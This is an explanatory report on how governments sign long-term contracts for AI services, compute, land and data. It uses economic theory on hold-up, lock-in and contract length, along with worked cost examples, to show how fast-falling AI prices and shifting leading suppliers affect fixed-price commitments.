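# Long-term public contracts for AI when capabilities change quickly

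## What long-term public contracts for AI are and how they bind

A long-term public contract for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement in which a government commits money, land, electricity or data for years or decades. Some are for software, such as a chatbot for civil servants or a system that searches aerial photographs for storm damage. Others are for compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In a third kind, a government gives access to public records, often health records, in return for money or services.

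The parts of a long-term public contract for AI become outdated at different rates. A power station or a land lease can serve for decades, while AI prices, capabilities and leading suppliers change within months. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, documented this mismatch in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The report cites an estimate by Stanford University researchers that the computing power behind notable AI models doubles about every five months. Army officials told GAO that the traditional approach, five years of development followed by years of maintenance, does not suit AI. A senior official at the government's central purchasing agency warned against buying the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, search engines that Google overtook.

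Few AI agreements are old enough to have results, so many lessons about them come from older long-term government contracts in other fields. These lessons may not all apply, since what holds for toll roads may not hold for software. Many roads and water systems operate under a concession, which gives a private firm the right to build or run a public service for a fixed period and earn income from it. Concessions are one type of public-private partnership (PPP), a long contract in which a private firm finances, builds and runs a public asset.

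### Services, compute and data

Most public buyers obtain AI as a service, paying for access to a system and outputs that the supplier provides continuously. GAO examined 13 AI systems at four US agencies and found that most of the contracts for them were for services. The agencies had retired three of the 13 by February 2026. GAO did not choose its sample to represent all federal purchases.

Some service contracts are short. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes their terms, using documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI expected to finish its work by July 2026, about a year after the award, whereas some of the Pentagon's other large technology contracts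 run for a decade (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Army's agreement with Palantir, a US data-analysis company, runs for up to ten years and replaces 75 earlier contracts (U.S. Army, 2025).

American states fall between these two cases. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, drew on more than 600 state contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had collected by 2023. The average length was seven years and the median value about $1 million. More than four in five of these contracts came through a joint purchasing platform, on which one state negotiates terms that others adopt. A few master agreements may therefore have set the length of hundreds of contracts, so the seven-year average is weaker evidence than it seems that each state deliberately chose that length.

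The best-documented long-term public contract for compute is the £1.03 billion deal that the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, signed with Microsoft in April 2021 for supercomputing from 2022 to 2032. The Met Office's award notice, *Supercomputing 2020+* (2021), provides for a technology refresh after five years and an optional extension of up to two years. The Met Office bought a service rather than a particular machine, so Microsoft can replace the hardware halfway through under the same contract.

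Contracts for land and power run much longer, with the government as landlord instead of customer. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered builders of AI data centres leases of up to 50 years on land at five bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The Army opened land at nine bases in November 2026, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. The US Department of Energy has also sought long leases on its own land. Its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (2025) asked companies to build, run and eventually dismantle the facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at their own expense.

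The department has gone further at Paducah in Kentucky, where it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a campus that will draw 1.8 gigawatts, and the energy company NextEra to build and own the power supply. The plan includes 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries and more than $100 billion of private money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. The partners announced the project in July 2026, so several new generations of models will probably have been released and replaced before the campus is complete.

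An offer of a 50-year lease does not always lead to one. At Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, one of the five Air Force sites, the interested companies decided not to bid, as Miller reports in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*.

Data agreements can also run for decades. The United States has been offering African governments health funding in exchange for access to disease data. In its template, it asked for 25 years of sharing data on disease specimens, which companies can use to develop vaccines, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, counted 18 African countries that had signed health agreements with the United States, some with data terms of up to 25 years. ProPublica reported that Uganda accepted its agreement, while officials in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the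 first versions offered to them. Kenya's government signed its agreement, but the country's courts halted it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

None of these health agreements is for buying AI, but they matter here because AI developers use large collections of health data. Over 25 years, developers may find uses for the data that neither government could have described at signing. Contracts for data software, such as NHS England's contract with Palantir for a shared data platform, raise the related problem of who can access the records and on what terms.

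In these examples, services run for one to ten years and compute for ten with a refresh halfway, while data terms reach 25 years and land leases 50. A "multi-decade AI contract" therefore usually ties a long-lived asset to a short-lived technology. Consider a hypothetical ministry that buys an AI service costing 100 million a year at signing and spends 200 million once on a site and power supply that last twenty years. Spread evenly, the site and power supply cost 10 million a year, a tenth of the bill for the service. If the ministry signs one twenty-year contract for everything to match the life of the site, it commits to services worth 2 billion at the opening price because of an asset that cost 200 million.

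### How much governments spend

The most current count for the United Kingdom comes from Tussell, a private firm that searches official contract notices for AI keywords. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) puts the total at 2,224 contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and mid-October 2026. Public bodies awarded £1.18 billion of this in 2025. The tracker gives both £1.54 billion and £1.59 billion for 2026 up to October, and either figure is a record.

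These sums are the value of contracts at award, not annual spending, so a single long contract can distort them. The Met Office's agreement with Microsoft makes up about a fifth of the £5.2 billion total and about nine-tenths of the 2021 figure, although the payments are spread over ten years and weather forecasting only partly involves AI.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, analysed 1,743 US federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had legally committed, or obligated, $7.2 billion under these contracts. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for 98.9%. The count omits contracts that include AI but don't mention it in their descriptions.

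Other methods give different totals. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put federal AI obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, while Denford and colleagues had found $675 million in their previous count, which ended in September 2023. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of the gap suggests that the total depends heavily on the rules for what counts as AI. On any of these counts, AI remains a small part of federal purchasing. Agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026).

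A contract's headline value can be far larger than the amount the government has committed to spend. When the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, it obligated just under $2 million. The Army's agreement with Palantir has a ceiling of $10 billion, which the Army describes as a maximum, not a commitment to buy. A government can still find it hard to leave such a contract, even if it owes very little under it.

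### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

For example, a town wants to stop running the old boilers in its schools. A company offers to build a boiler house and lay hot-water pipes under the streets, and the town signs a twenty-year contract at 2 million a year. The company spends 10 million on construction and another 1 million a year running the system.

The contract fixes the price, the classroom temperature and the time allowed for repairs. But a school may close, electric heat pumps may become much cheaper, or parliament may ban the fuel. The town's contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not say what happens in every future situation. All long contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance and haggling over each unlikely one would cost more than it is worth. The Nobel-winning economists Oliver Williamson and Oliver Hart built much of their work on the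 consequences of this incompleteness.

The pipes are a specific investment, meaning one that is worth much less outside the relationship it was made for. Nobody else will pay for pipes that lead only to this town's schools. Before the company lays them, it can walk away from a bad price. Afterwards, it will keep the system running at any price above its running costs of 1 million a year, because stopping would recover nothing. Suppose the town uses a gap in the contract to cut the payment to 1.1 million a year. Over twenty years the company would receive 22 million against total costs of 30 million and lose 8 million, but shutting down as soon as the pipes were laid would lose the full 10 million. Hold-up is the use of the other side's specific investment, once made, to extract better terms.

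The company can also hold up the town. Once the company's heat arrives, the town scraps its old boilers. If new boilers would cost 3 million and running them would cost as much as the company's present bill, the company can demand almost 3 million more in total over the remaining years before the town would save money by leaving.

This risk explains why long contracts exist. A company that expects the town to force worse terms on it later will either refuse to build or insist on a long term with a firm price. But the longer the term, the more events the parties will have failed to foresee, and each gap in the contract gives one of them a chance to renegotiate.

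The two sides of an AI agreement make different kinds of specific investment, meaning investment that is worth less outside the agreement. A firm that builds a data centre on a military base cannot move the building, so it has reason to ask for a contract lasting decades. Power plants are less specific if they can serve other customers. The Paducah plants, for example, will connect to the regional grid and are meant to produce more than the campus needs. Chips can move to another site, and a supplier can sell the same model to many buyers. In a service contract, the government often makes the specific investment by connecting its databases to the supplier's system, obtaining security approval and training its staff. A supplier of AI services therefore usually has a weaker case for a long term than a builder does.

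Existing AI contracts also leave large gaps. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were standard clauses of the kind found in any purchase. Only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, such as testing for bias. Counting clauses doesn't measure their strength, since one good audit clause can matter more than ten weak ones, but the count suggests that few of these contracts address problems specific to AI. Officials in charge of Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold suppliers to account. They added such requirements in follow-on contracts, which would have been harder to do under a single long contract.

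### How a government becomes locked in

Lock-in means that leaving a supplier or agreement costs so much that the buyer stays even when a better choice exists. The switching cost, which measures lock-in, is everything a buyer pays to change supplier, including migration, retraining, new security approval and lost work. In the heating example, the 3 million for new boilers is part of the town's switching cost, so it limits what the company can demand.

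The contract itself can create lock-in by obliging the town to buy a minimum amount of heat, or to make a termination payment to the supplier if it ends the contract early. The town can at least see these costs before it signs.

Technology can have the same effect without any such clause. The town's pipes may fit only the company's boiler house. In AI, the data may be in a format that only one supplier's software can read, or the buyer may lack rights to the system's results. Disaster-relief officials in the United States told GAO that they could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained the necessary rights when the contract was awarded. Even a well-planned change takes extra work. The Met Office reported that it ran its new supercomputer alongside the old one for more than a month before switching over.

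Staff habits are the hardest source to see. If the town's caretakers learn only the company's control panel, nobody may remember how to run a boiler when the contract ends. Kim and Kesari describe the same process in government offices, where employees learn the supplier's system instead of the underlying task. They cite Arkansas, which could not explain the details of a model it used to determine benefits under Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes.

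The first of these sources is weak in the Army's agreement with Palantir, because the Army has the option to buy but no obligation. The volume discounts and the merger of 75 contracts may still strengthen the other two, since each additional unit that uses the software adds data and trained staff that the Army would have to move. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use it, showed that a buyer may also have to leave a supplier unexpectedly.

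After an automated system fails, a government may still sign a long contract for its replacement. Michigan used an automated system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. In 2022 the state replaced it with a system from the consultancy Deloitte, at a projected cost of about $78 million over ten years. Kim and Kesari argue that agencies often respond to failure by turning to established suppliers and signing longer contracts. Michigan is their only detailed case, so the pattern is plausible but not well established.

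### The order of decisions

The order of the invented ministry's choices matters because each one narrows the next. The ministry should first write down and test its assumptions about future prices, AI capabilities and suppliers. Only then can it choose how long to commit, and whether to put land, power, chips and models in one contract or in several with different lengths. The price terms and upgrade rights depend on that split, as does who pays for a stranded asset, which is one that loses its use or income before its cost has been recovered.

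The ministry should plan its exit from the contract before it signs, while suppliers are still competing for the work. That is also the best time to limit what a supplier may do with public data and to ensure that the contract does not penalise later changes in the law. Finally, the ministry should prepare for renegotiation, which is a change to the main terms of a signed contract that the contract itself did not provide for. Renegotiation is common enough in infrastructure concessions that the ministry should expect it.

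## Writing down the assumptions and testing them

A ministry that signs a long-term agreement makes assumptions about the future that the contract may not record. Officials can write these down before they sign, covering the price, what the technology can do, how much of it the ministry will need, the supplier's standing, and what will be lawful and publicly acceptable. Beside each assumption, they can record today's value, the change that would make the assumption false, and who would notice that change.

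Take the hypothetical ministry, whose AI service costs 100 million a year. Suppose the service reads and summarises 20 million documents a year, at 5 each. The ministry's list might look like this:

| Assumption | Value at signing | Change that would break it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 per document | A rival offers the same quality for 10% less | A purchasing officer who collects rival quotes every six months |
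| Capability | 85% of summaries pass the ministry's own test | Two rivals reach 95% | The caseworkers who mark the test |
| Volume | 20 million documents a year | Fewer than 15 million or more than 30 million | The finance office, from monthly bills |
| Supplier's standing | Lenders charge the supplier 7% interest | New lenders want twice as much, or a major customer bans the supplier | A treasury official who follows the supplier's borrowing |
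| Law and public acceptance | Staff may send case files to the supplier | A court ruling, new law or scandal stops them | The ministry's lawyers |

The ministry can calculate the price threshold from its switching cost. Suppose it pays 100 million a year and moving to another supplier would cost 40 million. With four years left on the contract, a rival would have to charge 10% less to cover the cost of the move. With one year left, the rival would have to charge 40% less. The threshold changes every year, so the purchasing officer should recalculate it with each round of quotes.

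Everyone in the last column works for the ministry. The supplier will usually be the first to know that its costs have fallen, but it has no reason to tell the ministry.

Officials can test the list by imagining that they had signed a year or two earlier and checking which assumptions would have held.

### The price of a given capability

AI suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Buyers care more about the cost of getting a task done well, so researchers measure the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Roodman and Bye (2026) did this for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47%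 a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a doctoral-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The detailed measurements in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) begin in 2023, and three years of data are a weak basis for predicting prices over a twenty-year contract.

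Costs fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score was first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that suppliers briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, a fixed price costs a ministry most when it buys an ability that has only just appeared.

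Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price fell five- to tenfold a year, and cited earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall a year on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, the price would fall by more than two-thirds in a year. But reaching the top scores required more expensive models, so a ministry that always wants the best model may not see its bill fall.

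A ministry's bill will also fall more slowly than benchmark costs because, besides a model's answers, the ministry pays for security approval, connections to its databases, support, and people to check the results. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

### The price of chips

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, showed that token prices fell in 2026 while hourly rents rose for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. If a new model needs a tenth of the computation to give the same answer, the answer becomes much cheaper even when the GPU's rent rises by 40%.

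That was roughly the rise for the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, the investment platform Longport reported. SemiAnalysis's report *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a large group of chips to buying drugs. The shortage continued into the autumn. The H100's hourly rent was $3.28 in early September 2026, up from $2.69 a month before, according to Ornn, a company that sells data on compute prices. Ornn's figures are cited in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, an article on a South Korean news site.

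The latest figures are for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. In the three months to early December 2026, its hourly rent rose by 40% on Ornn's index, from $6.38 to $8.92, and by 20% on SemiAnalysis's, from $5.52 to $6.62 (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article). A ministry that records a chip price should therefore also record which index it used.

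Other reports suggested that the shortage was easing. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that SpaceX, which rents out part of its large stock of chips, cut the hourly rent of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11. SpaceX's original price was well above both indexes, so the cut may only have brought it closer to the market price.

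A larger surplus is possible. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction, with more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage and due in 2027. If demand grows more slowly than supply, rents could fall as quickly as they rose.

The useful life of chips is also uncertain. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. Rental prices for the H100 count against that view so far. Four years after its release, it still cost about 70% as much to rent as its successor, the H200, and half as much as the B200.

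Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributes part of the continuing demand for older chips to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The cheapest suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. This explanation is plausible, but high rents for old chips may also reflect a shortage of new ones, which would no longer hold rents up if new chips were in surplus.

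A chip's useful life also depends on its user. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* cites measurements in which identical chips lost value at rates that varied by 30 to 45% between customers. A ministry that plans to own chips therefore needs an assumption about their useful life that is based on its own use. If it replaces them every five years, its twenty-year site will house four sets.

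The ministry should record the price its agreement depends on. The cost of its document service follows the price of a given capability, so the ministry could track a token index such as Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which is updated daily. If it rents chips to run its own models, the hourly rental price matters more. A price clause can tie payments to an index of either price, but using the wrong one could raise the ministry's payments while the service it buys becomes cheaper.

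### Capability and the leading supplier

AI capabilities have changed as fast as prices. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, about fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

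Neither the revision of the benchmark nor OpenAI's access to it explains the rise. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch revised the problems in June 2026, leaving 43 in Tier 4 instead of 48, which is probably too small a change to matter much. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of those it had access to.

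A ministry cannot tell from a high benchmark score whether a model can do the ministry's work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks that its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The ministry should write its own test. Caseworkers could summarise 500 real documents, agree on what a good summary must contain, and use those criteria to mark summaries from the supplier and two rivals every six months. They should also include a few tasks that no model can yet do, to show when the service the ministry bought is no longer the best use of its money.

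The leading supplier can change within weeks. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, OpenAI held the record until 31 March 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it. OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, so it was sometimes unclear which model led. By November 2026 the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

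Which model leads also depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fourth on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. The ministry would be unwise to assume that its supplier will stay in first place. It usually needs the supplier only to stay close enough to rivals on the ministry's own test.

Older capabilities also become easier to get elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. If that gap persists, a ministry whose needs stay the same could run an adequate model on its own hardware after about a year, giving it an alternative to its supplier.

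### Volume, standing and the law

It is hard to predict how much AI a ministry will need, because people find more uses for AI as it improves. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. It also estimated that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

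Forecasts can also be too high. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to rent. Since even AI companies have misjudged their needs, a ministry should record a range instead of a single figure and ask what the contract would cost at both ends. A take-or-pay clause makes low use expensive because the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it doesn't use it.

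The supplier's standing includes its finances. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays 7% interest on most of its debt. Buyers of its newer bonds wanted returns of 15 to 16%. Rike and Buchanan, citing another analyst, say a company with $1 billion in annual loan repayments would pay $80 million more a year if it borrowed at 15% instead of 7%. A supplier borrowing at the higher rate may have to raise prices or cut back its service. Bond prices are public, so a treasury official can follow them without the supplier's cooperation.

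Political standing can change faster. The Pentagon went from signing an agreement with Anthropic in mid-2025 to removing its model in 2026.

Changes in law can have equally quick effects. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Сизов reports that some suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers within weeks. A government that relies on a foreign supplier could likewise lose its service because of a decision in the supplier's home country. Domestic courts can also halt an agreement, as Kenya's did with the country's health agreement with the United States.

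### What a fixed price would cost the ministry

Suppose the market price of the ministry's service falls 30% a year. At market prices, the ministry would pay 100 million in the first year, then 70, 49, 34 and 24 million, or 277 million over five years. At a fixed price of 100 million a year, it would pay 500 million. Over twenty years, the totals would be 333 million and 2,000 million.

The market total over *n* years, in millions, is 100 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / 0.3. It never exceeds about 333 million, while the fixed total grows by 100 million every year. By the tenth year the market price is only 4 million, so the ministry overpays by 96 million that year.

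The 30% rate is only an illustration, and is much slower than the 13-fold fall that Roodman and Bye found. The table compares it with two other cases. In the second row, the half of the bill that covers the model falls 13-fold a year, while the half that covers support, security and checking stays the same. In the third row, a shortage raises the price by 30% a year for two years before it starts to fall by 30% a year.

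| Market price of the service | Fixed price, 5 years | Market price, 5 years | Fixed price, 20 years | Market price, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% a year | 500 | 277 | 2,000 | 333 |
| Half the bill falls 13-fold a year, half stays the same | 500 | 304 | 2,000 | 1,054 |
| Rises 30% a year for two years, then falls 30% a year | 500 | 600 | 2,000 | 792 |

*All figures in millions.*

The first two rows are nearly the same over five years but differ threefold over twenty, so the exact size of the twenty-year loss is uncertain. The fixed price still costs far more in every row.

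In the third row, the fixed price protects the buyer for five years and saves it 100 million. A compute shortage like this is possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute could become more than ten times as expensive. Patel reasons that as AI learns to do more of the work of highly skilled people, buyers will pay more for the chips that run it, at least until factories can produce many more of them.

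The rise in H100 rents shows what this protection can be worth. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year cost about $14.9 million in October 2025 and about $20.6 million in March 2026. Longer commitments can save more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that contracts for computing capacity brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt when they lasted three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million when they lasted five years. Part of the difference may come from when the parties signed, since rents rose during 2026.

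Long contracts do not always come with a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 some buyers were paying more than the current rate to secure a future supply of chips. A low fixed price protects the buyer only if the supplier can afford to honour it, so the supplier's finances matter most in a shortage.

The biggest omission from these sums is the growth in demand as AI improves. Suppose the ministry processes 43% more documents each year, enough to offset a 30% annual fall in price. Its bill at market prices then stays at 100 million a year, or 500 million over five years. If the contract fixes the price at 5 per document, the ministry pays 1,155 million, and its overpayment grows from 223 million to 655 million. If the contract instead fixes the total at 100 million a year for unlimited use, the ministry pays 500 million, the same as at market prices. A supplier would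 probably limit use under such a contract, so the ministry should check whether its contract fixes a price per document or a total.

The sums also count a payment in twenty years as equal to one today. Discounting future payments at 3.5% a year reduces the twenty-year totals to 1,471 million at the fixed price and 309 million at market prices, so the gap is still large.

Finally, the calculations leave out any discount for a long commitment. To match the market over five years in the first row, the supplier would have to cut its fixed price by 45%, to about 55 million a year. Such a discount is conceivable, since five-year contracts for computing capacity cost less than half the short-term rate in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison. To match the market over twenty years, the supplier would have to charge 17 million a year from the start for a service that sells for 100 million.

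## Choosing how long to commit

A twenty-year contract for the ministry's document service at a fixed price would cost six times the total at market prices, but the service's site and power supply might justify a commitment of that length. The right term depends on what the supplier has to build and how much of that spending it could recover from another customer.

### What a long term buys

Somebody has to pay for buildings and power lines before they earn anything. Suppose a private firm spends the 200 million on the ministry's site and power supply and wants an 8% return. To recover its money in equal payments over *n* years, it must charge this much a year, in millions:

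200 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻ⁿ)

Recovering 200 million plus the firm's return takes 50.1 million a year over five years, 29.8 million over ten, or 20.4 million over twenty. Dividing 200 million by twenty years gives only 10 million a year because it leaves out the firm's return.

A longer term makes each payment smaller without making the site cheaper. The ministry pays 50.1 million a year over five years, or 250 million in total, and 20.4 million a year over twenty, or 407 million. At 8% interest, both are worth 200 million today. The longer term saves money only if investors accept a lower return because the ministry has guaranteed their income for longer. At 6%, the twenty-year payment falls to 17.4 million a year. A government that can borrow at 4% and builds the site itself would pay 14.7 million a year, but it would bear the risk of cost overruns. Cheaper finance is therefore a weaker argument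 for a long private contract than the fall in annual payments suggests.

The annual price of a five-year contract depends on how much the firm expects to get for the site when the contract ends. After five payments of 20.4 million, the firm still has 174 million to recover. If it could sell the site for that much, it could offer the contract at 20.4 million a year. If it could sell for 100 million, it would need 33 million a year, and if it expected to recover nothing, it would need 50.1 million a year.

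Long terms can also secure supply. A power company may refuse to build a plant for a customer that can leave after two years. In the chip shortage of 2026, some buyers paid extra to reserve future capacity. A ministry that runs an essential service on rented chips has good reason to pay extra to reserve the minimum capacity it is sure to need.

### Hold-up and the length of a contract

The site's resale value limits how much the ministry can extract from the firm after construction. In 1978 the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian called the amount at risk the appropriable quasi-rent, which is the difference between what an asset earns in one relationship and what it would earn in its next best use. Suppose the ministry pays 20.4 million a year for the site and the next best tenant would pay 12 million. Without a binding contract, the ministry could cut its payment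 to just above 12 million and the firm would still prefer it to the other tenant, so 8.4 million a year is at risk. A contract for the life of the site protects that money, but the firm would not need this protection if the other tenant would also pay 20.4 million.

Oliver Williamson explained where these gaps come from. Crocker and Masten (1996) list four sources in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*: equipment made for one customer, a location next to that customer, skills useful only in that relationship, and capacity that would stand idle if the customer left.

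In Williamson's theory, a long contract suits specific investments in a fairly predictable setting. If the future is hard to predict, contracts for such investments work badly, and the buyer may do better to own the asset. But a public department that owns the asset has less incentive than a private firm to hold down expenses. For the ministry, the argument for ownership applies much more to the site, which nobody can move, than to chips, which the supplier can reuse.

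Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1988 work on incomplete contracts focused on investments that a court cannot check. Suppose the supplier could spend 6 million adapting its system to the ministry's older forms, and the improvement would be worth 10 million to the two sides together. No clause can define how carefully the supplier should do this. If the two sides would later split the 10 million equally, the supplier would lose 1 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. Economists call this underinvestment. The ministry may also hesitate to clean up its records if the supplier will capture part of the benefit at the next renewal.

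### Notice periods

A long fixed-price contract reduces underinvestment because the supplier keeps any cost savings until the contract ends. *Contracting on Time* (Guriev and Kvasov, 2005) derives how long such a contract should be. In its model, a buyer continuously purchases a service from a supplier who keeps investing in it. Each investment lowers the supplier's costs and raises the service's value to the buyer. At an unpredictable time, a better alternative appears and the buyer wants to leave. The buyer has all the bargaining power, so without a contract the supplier would invest nothing.

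The seller invests too little if the term is too short and too much if it is too long, because a long term lets the seller ignore the chance that the buyer will soon have something better. Even a well-chosen term stops giving the right incentive as time passes. A nine-month contract signed in January protects the seller for only eight more months by February, so the two sides would have to renew it constantly to keep the incentive right.

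An evergreen contract avoids this problem. It runs indefinitely until the buyer gives notice, and the notice period is always the same length, so the seller has the same protection every month. When interest is small and investments hold their value, Guriev and Kvasov's formulas are simple:

- best fixed term = (1 + *R*) × *D*
- best notice period = *R* × *D*

*D* is the expected time until a better alternative appears. *R* is the buyer's gain from a little more investment divided by the seller's gain. If the ministry expects a better supplier after two years (*D* = 2 years) and gains 0.5 from the extra investment for every 1 that the seller gains (*R* = 0.5), the best fixed term is three years and the best notice period is one year.

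AI doesn't fully fit the model's assumptions. With the same numbers, if the benefit of an investment shrinks by about 63% a year or more, including interest, no fixed term or notice period gives the seller exactly the right incentive. Work on adapting one AI model may well lose value that fast when the next arrives. The economic model also assumes that renegotiation costs nothing, but a ministry may need approval from the treasury or parliament for each change. Needing such approvals favours the evergreen contract, which the parties don't have to renew.

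A one-year notice period cannot protect a firm that has just spent 200 million on a site. Guriev and Kvasov point out that many real contracts therefore combine a long fixed term, which protects the initial investment, with a shorter notice period, which protects later upkeep. The contracts they cite for aluminium and petroleum coke (a refinery by-product) usually ran for 8 to 20 years, with notice periods of six months to two years.

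### Evidence from coal and gas

The best-known test of the theory is *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987), which compared 277 contracts between US coal mines and electricity companies. Joskow could not directly measure how specific each investment was, so he used features of the trade that make it hard to change partner. Power stations in the western United States depended on a few distant mines and had boilers suited to a particular coal, while eastern stations could choose among many small mines. Some stations stood next to the mine that supplied them.

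The results fit the theory. Crocker and Masten report that, other things equal, western contracts ran 11 years longer than eastern ones, and contracts for stations at the mine mouth ran 12 years longer still. Each additional million tons of coal added 13 years. This estimate can hold only over a limited range, because five million extra tons would otherwise add 65 years.

Joskow's comparison does not settle whether building next to a mine leads to a long contract, because a company that already expects a long relationship may decide to build there. *Regulation and Contract Design*, an article in the Journal of Industrial Economics, addresses this problem by using the 1990 changes to the US Clean Air Act, which altered power companies' need for specific investments for reasons outside their contracts. It also found wide support for the theory.

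Contracts also became shorter when buyers gained alternatives. In *Determinants of Contract Duration*, Kozhevnikova and Lange studied 1,914 coal contracts from a period when railway reform made distant mines easier to reach and power stations learned to burn different kinds of coal. Contracts tended to be shorter when spot markets, where buyers purchase coal without a long contract, were more active. They still tended to be longer for large quantities and for power stations next to the mine. The average contract length fell from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*.

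A ministry buying access to an AI model is like an eastern power station, because it has several suppliers within reach. A firm building a power plant for one data centre is more like a power station built beside a coal mine. But coal prices were fairly stable in the years studied, so the coal studies provide little evidence about how long to commit when prices change quickly.

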